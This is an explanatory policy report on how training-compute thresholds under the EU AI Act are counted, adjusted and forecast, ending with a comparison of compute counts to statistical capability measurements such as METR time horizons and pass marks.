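The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and developers can disagree about what that includes. Erben and colleagues, whose conclusions are not the Commission's, proposed counting all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, as well as computation that produces training material tailored to the model at its current stage.

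Erben and colleagues' example of tailored material is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search through possible continuations and about 10^11 FLOP to train its network on the result, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the computation. They count the search because its results suited the network's level of play at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another model.

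The researchers would exclude compute used for experiments that the developer abandons, since these add nothing to the final parameters, and compute used to generate a synthetic dataset that could be reused to train other models. The Commission counts the operations that generate synthetic data unless the data are publicly accessible, but it does not count the earlier training of the model that generates them. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private data and 8 × 10^24 to train on them. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule and 8 × 10^24 under the researchers' rule, so only the Commission's rule puts the model above the 10^25 threshold.

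Training compute is harder to count when a developer combines models. If a developer merges several models into a single set of parameters, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute spent on each, counting any shared starting model once. But if the developer uses existing models as the starting point for a mixture-of-experts model, they would by default count only the compute of the largest. A model built from ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would then fall below the EU threshold before any further training, although the ten took 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The researchers concede that developers could hide compute this way, but they have seen no evidence that the practice would become common and would reconsider the rule if it did.

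Even a complete count of training compute can miss changes in capability. The US research institute AllenAI trained Tülu 405B, in a late stage, on pairs of better and worse answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the compute used for the original model, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain was small, but Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can greatly improve particular abilities, including dangerous ones. They would let the regulator ask for details of a technique even if it uses hardly any compute.

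Changing which training compute counts toward a threshold can be as disruptive as changing the threshold itself. If a developer is training a model with a new method that the rules don't count, and the regulator adds that method during training, the model may end up above 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would therefore count new methods by default and exempt them only on stated grounds. Developers would then have less reason to hope that a new method won't count, and less to lose when the regulator examines it.

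### Two estimates for one model

Erben and colleagues compared estimates based on parameters with estimates based on hardware for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would compare the geometric mean of the two estimates with the threshold. Suppose the estimate from parameters is 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the one from hardware is 1.12 × 10^25:

√(8 × 10^24 × 1.12 × 10^25) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

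This model would escape the extra duties, even though one of its two estimates is above the threshold.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for a regulator that wants only one estimate. It works for any kind of training and reveals little about the model's design. However, it cannot distinguish between two techniques that run on the same chips, so it is much less useful under a rule that exempts particular techniques. It also misses computation on other companies' hardware, for example when a developer pays for answers from a competitor's model and trains on them.

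The parameter method can overestimate compute for unusual designs. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues calculate that the factor of 6 in the short formula could fall to about 0.16 for these models. A run estimated at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the usual factor would then count as about 10^24. But they based the calculation on energy use, and the number of operations may not fall by the same proportion.

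To limit paperwork, the researchers would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total training compute. A developer that tracks 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used up to 11.25 × 10^24, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The researchers consider such errors tolerable because compute thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart. That is reasonable for a regulator that wants to find roughly the right group of models, but for a developer close to the threshold, its duties may still depend on how compute is counted.

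Regulators could also investigate models whose test results are unusually good for their declared compute. This might reveal a developer that under-reported its compute, but it would also cast suspicion on one that had found a better training method. Erben and colleagues would add protected channels for whistleblowers, who could tell regulators which had happened.

### The time of notification

The two-week period starts when a developer knows that its model will exceed the threshold, but the Act does not define when a developer knows this. Erben and colleagues would start the period once the developer has settled its plans and committed its chips. In their study's summary, they estimate that this happens three to four weeks before training, but in the detailed timeline their estimate is less than two weeks. They add that the timing differs between companies and that little about it is public.

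At this stage the developer can report the number and type of its chips, the share of their peak speed it expects to use, the planned length of the run and the assumptions behind its estimate. The Commission can check the arithmetic but learns little about risk. Erben and colleagues therefore want the developer to report again when training ends and once more when the model is final. An early notice would mainly give the Commission time to prepare staff and equipment for testing.

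The early notice depends on training having a clear beginning. If a developer trains a model continuously, total compute rises without a single decision to cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should notify once it commits to a programme that it expects will pass the threshold within a set period. Regulators would still have to define the period. A developer that starts from zero and forecasts 2 × 10^24 FLOP a month would expect to pass 10^25 in its sixth month. It would have to notify at once if the period were a year, but could wait if it were three months.

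### Choosing how many models to cover

Erben and colleagues advised raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They thought the lower threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Each assessment may take considerable expertise, and a regulator with a fixed staff would have to examine each model less closely as the number of models grew.

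The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, had a similar group in mind, assuming that 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties for systemic risk. Both figures fit a market of ten companies with one or two such models each. If each company trained four, the same ten providers would have 40 models. The chairs' assumption would still hold, but the researchers' target would require a higher threshold. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to limit the number of companies it supervises or the number of models it tests.

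Raising the threshold once would not keep the group of models above it stable for long. If the Commission had adopted 10^26 when the study appeared in October 2025, and compute for the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, the threshold would have had to rise to 10^27 by mid-2027 to keep pace. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, and each review would have to allow for the compute used in the largest runs doubling before the next. Reviewers would look at the number of models above the threshold, the abilities of recent models and evidence of more efficient training.

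For day-to-day work, the researchers lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could respond to a sudden breakthrough and build up knowledge that an occasional committee would lack. They admit that developers would face more uncertainty than under a fixed schedule, but expect the benefits to outweigh it. Their case is stronger for emergencies than for ordinary growth, which a regulator can forecast well enough to follow a schedule.

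Algorithmic progress is a problem for the framework because the threshold might have to fall if training became more efficient faster than training runs grew. A lower threshold would also cover many older models, unless the regulator exempted those developed before a certain date. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort and rely on other regulatory tools as abilities spread to smaller models. They note that measuring efficiency at the scale of the largest models is too expensive for outside researchers, and suggest that the authorities pay for experiments that remove one improvement at a time to measure its contribution.

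A second danger is that developers stop enlarging their main training runs and instead improve existing models with methods that use less compute. Capability would then rise while compute hardly did, and no adjustment of the threshold would make compute track capability again. The researchers saw no sign of this in 2025. However, they cited an estimate that DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, and admitted that they would probably not have predicted this a year earlier.

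### The dispute over raising 10^25

In a document dated 20 January 2025, before the duties had begun to apply, the French government urged the Commission to update the EU threshold and the other criteria for systemic risk by 2 August of that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The document also called for a pause in new EU legislation. The two requests were compatible because the Commission could change the threshold without a new law.

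Germany also pushed for a higher threshold, and both governments wanted to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold, together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 on an update, and preferred to keep it separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

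In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which could have reduced the Commission's reliance on compute. Two months later, the Commission had not committed to a new threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

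The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the AI Omnibus. The law postponed many duties for AI used in areas such as employment and credit, but it did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An online edition of the Act published after the Omnibus took effect still gives the training-compute threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations.

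The threshold has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over the most advanced models. It can now demand access to a model, require changes, have the model withdrawn, or fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as the preferred first step, with formal powers used if those are not enough.

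Supporters of a higher threshold can point to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is based on comparison with the most advanced models. A threshold that brings in dozens of weaker models no longer fits that definition. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that updates should ensure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". It estimated that training a model with 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros and noted that a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. As computing gets cheaper, companies with much smaller budgets will be able to train models with 10^25 FLOP.

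The case for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP rests on another reason the Commission has given. In its answers to developers' questions, it says that this much compute indicates a possible significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Such harm depends on what the model can do and how many people use it, regardless of whether a competitor has a better model. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI uses, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP in spring 2026 would match one trained with about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2023. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore remove the automatic duties from models far more capable than those lawmakers had in mind when they chose 10^25.

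Better measurement would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the threshold's purpose. A higher threshold suits the Commission if it wants to examine the leading models, but not if it wants to examine every model that could cause serious harm. The Act's definition favours a focus on the leading models, but the Commission could still designate other dangerous models individually if they fell below a higher threshold. It would need enough information to find them, and some of that information comes from automatic notifications, which would end for models below the new threshold.

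Legal predictability is a weaker reason to keep the current threshold than it seems, because raising the threshold would release developers from duties without making any lawful model unlawful. American computer makers could tolerate frequent increases in the export limits for a similar reason. The main losers would be companies that had already paid to comply. If one developer spent €5 million on compliance while a competitor waited for the threshold to rise, the increase would reward the competitor for waiting. The Commission could reduce that incentive by announcing that any increase would apply only to models whose training began after a certain date.

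Uncertainty about whether the Commission will act may be worse for developers than either outcome. A company that planned a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in spring 2026 had to prepare for duties that might disappear before it released the model. The company would have known it needed to prepare if the Commission had ruled out an increase until 2028, and it could have planned around a fixed date if the Commission had announced one for raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. About 20 months have passed since France's request, and at fourfold annual growth the largest training runs would grow tenfold in that time. Twice-yearly reviews would require the Commission to decide much faster than it has so far.

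## How many models a fixed compute threshold covers over time

While the European Commission considers its threshold, developers keep releasing models above it. Counts and forecasts of those models are the most direct evidence of how stable the threshold's coverage is.

### A forecast to 2028

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models developers will release above several compute thresholds. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in the research institute Epoch AI's database of notable models. They left out 2024 because Epoch adds models to the database some months after their release. A model counts as notable if, for example, it set a record on a recognised test, cost more than $1 million to train or had over a million monthly users.

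They began with all the computation that AI developers perform, for training and everything else. An existing forecast implied that this total would grow 3.4 times a year, while the database suggested 6.3 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at about 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this computation to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

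Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for 90% of the total, and the next tenfold band accounted for about 9%. Each band gets about ten times as much compute as the one below it, but each model in it also uses about ten times as much, so every band contains roughly the same number of models.

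The table shows the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three columns of figures count all models released by the end of the year, and the last counts only that year's new models.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
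| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The steady figures in the last column follow almost entirely from the assumptions. Kumar and Manning assume that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of a year's training compute. If it takes 16%, the top band, which gets 90%, has 90 ÷ 16, or about 5.6, times as much compute as the largest run. If the average model in the band is 40% as large as the biggest one, the band contains 5.6 ÷ 0.4 = 14 models. The calculation does not include growth in computing, so the count stays flat as long as developers divide their compute in the same way.

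A fixed threshold, by contrast, falls further behind the largest training run each year. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, it moves up about 0.6 of a tenfold band of compute annually. With 15 new models in each band every year, the threshold covers about nine more new models each year than the year before. The median estimates of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP are close to this, rising by 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028, so that each rise is eight larger than the last.

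Kumar and Manning also applied their method to 2020–2023, and all 24 actual counts fell within its 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is a weak test because they set the method's parameters using data from the same years.

The EU may regulate more or fewer models than the forecast suggests. Some developers will offer their models only in China, for example, while companies that modify existing models may come under the rules without appearing in the forecast. The database also misses many models far below the frontier. In 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, developers trained only two models with more than 10^23 FLOP, the figure that the Commission now uses to identify general-purpose models. By May 2025 there were at least 324, of which Epoch considered 156 notable. As the frontier advances, the database could also miss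 many models above 10^25 FLOP, making the forecasts increasingly too low.

### Epoch AI's projections and counts

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the same database but a different method. Epoch's researchers projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of training runs, then distributed a growing number of models across the sizes below it. They expected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028. Kumar and Manning's medians for the same dates are 7, 24 and 47. Epoch expected 235 by 2030, or 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. Neither team modelled the effect of regulation on what developers train.

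Actual counts are hard to obtain. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that were probably below it but might not be, so the true number could have been as high as 55. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two models above the threshold each month in 2024. At that pace there would be about 67 by November 2026, fewer than Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 for the end of that year.

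Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it. It labelled nine of its 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. For closed models, it often estimates compute from test scores, based on how the two are related in models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly putting it above the EU threshold.

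Estimates of the compute used to train a model can differ widely, as they do for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch's list gives it 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A commenter in *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a LessWrong discussion, put it at 100 to 200 times the compute of two Chinese models trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or between 3 and 6 × 10^26. The 10^26 threshold that US lawmakers have favoured falls between the two estimates. OpenAI presumably knows the actual figure, so the uncertainty affects outside researchers and rival companies more than it affects OpenAI.

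### Two opposite drifts

A regulator has to raise a compute threshold over time to track the leading developers, but lower it to track a given level of ability. The two thresholds diverge quickly, according to current estimates.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate, which is faster than the fourfold growth that Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024. GPT-4, the largest model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch's estimate. Two years of fivefold growth from there give:

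2 × 10^25 × 5 × 5 = 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025

This is 50 times the EU threshold and matches Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run according to an undated Epoch summary.

For the opposite drift, suppose efficiency improves threefold a year. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would then take this much three years later:

10^25 ÷ (3 × 3 × 3) ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The table shows both adjustments for March of each year, starting from 10^25 FLOP in 2023, about half of what GPT-4 had used.

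| Year | Threshold kept at half the largest run | Threshold kept at the abilities of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 3,400. A threshold that stays at 10^25 FLOP covers many models far behind the leaders and misses smaller ones that match GPT-4. The two Chinese models in the forum comment, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, came out in 2025. With threefold progress a year, their 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

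Lowering the threshold that far would cover hundreds of models and, eventually, ones that people run at home. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, abilities that appear in the leading models are likely to be widely available in less than a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer. Duties on a few large developers would do little about an ability that had spread so widely. A regulator might still want early notice of the first models with it, and a threshold near the frontier works better for that.

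Raising the threshold on a fixed schedule would also be risky, because growth may not stay at fivefold a year. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that an Epoch analyst did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If he was right, the largest run of 2026 fell well short of the 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP implied by the trend, and a threshold raised to half the trend value would have covered no new models.

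### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The threefold rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year, and Epoch gives 1.8- to 5.3-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares four estimates, converted here to yearly factors. The last column shows how much compute would be needed three years later to match the abilities of a 10^25 FLOP model.

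| What researchers measured | Yearly reduction in compute or cost | Confidence interval | Equivalent of 10^25 FLOP after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| Pre-training compute of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| Compute for a fixed score in image classification | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) | 6.3 × 10^23 |
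| Only those gains in language models that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | Not given | 7.7 × 10^24 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct method, which looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute. The compute needed fell by between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. At the median rate, a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^22 FLOP three years later. The researchers had few data points and consider the method quite unreliable.

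The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The price of running a model can fall while the cost of training it stays the same, and progress in classifying images may not match progress in answering science questions. Studies of pre-training also leave out gains from later stages of training.

Gains also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over a decade with experiments on very small models, where all the tested improvements together gave only an eightfold gain at about 10^15 FLOP. Most of the progress at the scale of 2023 comes from two changes that help large models much more than small ones. The move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer contributed 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The other change is a better balance between model size and the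 amount of training text.

A regulator can't divide its compute threshold by three every year and expect it to keep matching the same level of capability. The big efficiency gains came in a few jumps, and a change that saves a lot of compute at 10^25 FLOP may save less at 10^23 FLOP.

One proposed solution is to count "effective compute", which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* mentions as a way to account for better algorithms. The regulator would multiply a model's training compute by the efficiency gained since a base year. If efficiency tripled each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP three years after the base year would count as 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, but as only 1.3 × 10^24 if the regulator counted just the gains that do not depend on scale. The threshold could stay at 10^25 FLOP, but developers could no longer tell from their own records whether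 a model exceeded it. They would have to wait for the regulator's multiplier and might dispute it.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Developers can also improve efficiency by moving computation from one stage of training to another. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the training stages after the main run. These include reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and the training program makes the approaches that succeed more likely to be used again.

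Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer use about a tenth of the pre-training compute and get the same performance, though the figure varies from test to test. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. If cost is proportional to compute, a model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP under the old method would take about 6.5 × 10^24 under the new one, which is below the EU threshold.

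OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and computing power for the necessary experiments. Rivals such as Anthropic were ahead in coding, and OpenAI needed a better model soon.

The substitution may be temporary. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could expand post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of pre-training to the same size in eight months. Further growth would then raise total training compute about as fast as larger pre-training runs do. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra at the top of its capabilities index in September 2026, but readers cannot judge the forecast from a high score alone, because the relationship between scores and compute changed with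 GPT-5.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, weakens the link in another way. Suppose a developer has a model with 500 billion active parameters that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It uses this model to write a trillion tokens of private training text, at 2 operations per parameter for each token. It then trains a model of 20 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens that include this text:

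writing the text: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP

training the small model: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The Commission's guidelines count the small model as 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP because they exclude the large model's own training. The small model can still acquire abilities that its developer first obtained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Inference compute, which the thresholds leave out, can also replace training compute when a user has a model reason for longer or keeps the best of many attempts. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example of an ability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered at once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could use much more computation for each answer.

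Training uses compute once, while inference uses it for every answer, so trading training compute for inference compute is most attractive to people who need few answers. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens, so a hundred attempts at an answer take 2 × 10^17. The 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP saved on training would cover about 500 million answers with a hundred attempts each. A company with a billion users would soon exceed that number, but a small group looking for security flaws in one piece of software would not come close. Inference is also becoming more efficient. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

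Developers often do not know how much inference compute others will use, so adding it to the training total would make it much harder to predict which models the threshold covers. A regulator could instead use the training threshold to select models and then test them with ample inference compute. This approach would still miss models below the threshold that become dangerous only when someone uses a lot of inference compute.

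### Thresholds tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning suggest a relative threshold. At the start of each quarter, the regulator would identify the largest model so far, and the rules would cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that model's compute. They forecast that this would keep the number of newly covered models at a median of 14 to 16 a year, while a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover 48 new models in 2028.

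Actual counts have varied more than the medians. The database contains 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. In 2024 the largest run hardly grew but many companies caught up, and Kumar and Manning's median for that year is 31. Epoch's scenarios for 2030 have between 3 and 56 models in this range, depending on how many companies can afford such runs.

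A single release can also raise the threshold sharply. Before February 2025, the largest run in Epoch's list was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of one tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. xAI's release of Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would have raised it ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. All 25 models in the list with a numerical estimate are above the earlier threshold, but only six are above the later one. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model released the same month, would have fallen below it, at 3.4 × 10^25. Most of the best models at the time used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. A relative threshold can therefore exempt some of the most capable models because one company has trained a larger model less efficiently.

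| Threshold | Effect on coverage | What a developer must know to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | Grows every year | Its own training compute |
| One tenth of the largest run | Steadier on average, with large swings | Its own compute and its rivals' largest run |
| Raised on published dates | Steady only if growth matches the schedule | Its own compute and the schedule |

The greater problem for developers is that the threshold depends on their rivals' models, so a company cannot tell from its own records whether it is covered. For example, a company might plan a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and believe that GPT-4.5 is the largest model so far. It would be covered under Epoch's estimate, which puts the threshold at 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but not under the estimate from the forum, which puts it between 3 and 6 × 10^25.

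The regulator could solve part of this problem by publishing the current threshold and applying the value in force when training began. But a threshold set at exactly one tenth of the largest run would reveal that run's size, which the company behind it may want to keep secret. Rounding the threshold to the nearest 10^25 FLOP would hide some of the detail. The regulator would also need reliable figures from companies that had not released their largest models in its jurisdiction. Ansari points out that compute regulation in the EU and the United States has relied on figures that developers report themselves.

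Kumar and Manning do not choose between the two kinds of threshold, because the choice depends on whether a model's danger comes from its absolute scale or from its lead over other models. If it comes from absolute scale, their other suggestion fits better, which is to keep the models in scope, reduce the duties for those that pose less risk, and give the regulator more staff.

### Evidence of bunching below AI thresholds

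No published study appears to have tested whether AI developers choose the size of their training runs to stay below a legal threshold. Kumar and Manning mention that regulation might make companies less willing to release covered models, but did not measure this. The bunching that economists found among French firms is therefore still a prediction for training runs, although it has clearly occurred with chips under export controls.

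If developers were keeping models just below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, existing data would hardly show it. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be a typical case, but an estimate off by up to a factor of 2.2 could put it anywhere between 4.3 × 10^24 and 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch lists six models with estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the threshold, where avoidance should have left a gap. This is weak evidence against avoidance, because several of the six came out before the EU's duties were settled and none of the estimates is exact enough to show which side of the threshold the model is on.

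Developers can also have other reasons for smaller runs. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 for commercial and technical reasons, and DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips. A researcher would need accurate compute figures for many models on both sides of the threshold, from before and after the duties began in August 2025. The Commission is in the best position to collect these figures, but it receives notifications only for models above 10^25 FLOP and would have to ask developers about models just below.

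## Why a capability measurement differs from a count

If the European Commission had every developer's hardware records, it could work out fairly exactly which models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but it could not learn from any records which models can help a beginner break into a company's network. That requires testing, and two competent testers can get very different results for the same model. This mainly affects predictability for developers and stability between rivals, because neither a developer nor a rival state can rely on a threshold if the result depends on who does the testing.

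| | Warheads or chips | Capability of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What people observe | The objects themselves | Answers to a sample of tasks |
| Second measurement | A recount gives the same number | Different tasks, tools or scoring rules can give a different number |
| Unit | One warhead or one chip | None that everyone accepts |
| Adding up | 500 chips and 300 chips make 800 | Two models that each solve 40% of the tasks may together solve anything from 40% to 80% |
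| Change over time | Only when someone builds, moves or destroys one | Can rise after release without further training |

New START's inspectors also worked from a sample, opening only a few missiles a year. But each missile held a definite number of warheads, so opening them all would have given the total. An ability such as hacking has no such total, because nobody can list all the tasks that make it up.

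### Estimates from a sample of tasks

The best-known attempt to put general capability on a numerical scale is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has a model try each task several times, and fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling choices, which can be written as:

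chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)

When a task is exactly as long as the model's horizon, the chance is 50%. The slope describes how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is

12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours

A threshold of "ten hours" would therefore be meaningless without a success rate, because this model would be above it at 50% and far below it at 80%.

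The estimates are also imprecise. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks and put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 12 hours. Only 31 of the tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a February estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the threshold had been 24 hours, a regulator could not have told whether Opus 4.6 was above or below it.

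Changing the test tasks alone can move a model across a threshold. When METR adopted a new set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Under a three-hour threshold, GPT-5 would have been exempt with the old tasks and covered with the new ones.

The choice of curve matters less than the choice of tasks, but it can lower a model's estimated horizon when the model does better, whereas acquiring another missile never lowers a country's missile count. METR calculated that if Claude Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve stays higher for long tasks, so removing those failures lowers the estimate.

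Estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that inflates every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate.

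A threshold on the speed of progress might therefore be easier to apply, but it would not be exact either. Anthropic has set a line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in November METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The interval was 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the twofold rate where Anthropic set its line.

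### A pass mark on 40 tasks

Suppose a law requires safeguards for every model that can solve at least half of all tasks of a certain kind. Testers give each model 40 such tasks and apply the safeguards if it solves 20 or more. A model that would solve 45% of all such tasks should be exempt. On average it solves 18 of the 40, with a standard deviation of

√(40 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 3.1

It therefore reaches 20 by chance in about 32% of tests. A model with a true success rate of 55% should be covered, but it scores below 20 in about 21% of tests.

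| Rule | 45% model covered by mistake | 55% model exempted by mistake | Sent for more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover from 20 of 40 | 32% | 21% | None |
| Cover from 200 of 400 | 2.5% | 2% | None |
| Buffer zone: exempt below 16 of 40, cover from 25, test again in between | 2% | 2% | 77% |
| Cover only with 95% confidence that the true rate is above half (26 of 40) | 1% | 87% | None |
| Exempt only with 95% confidence that the true rate is below half (14 of 40 or fewer) | 87% | 1% | None |

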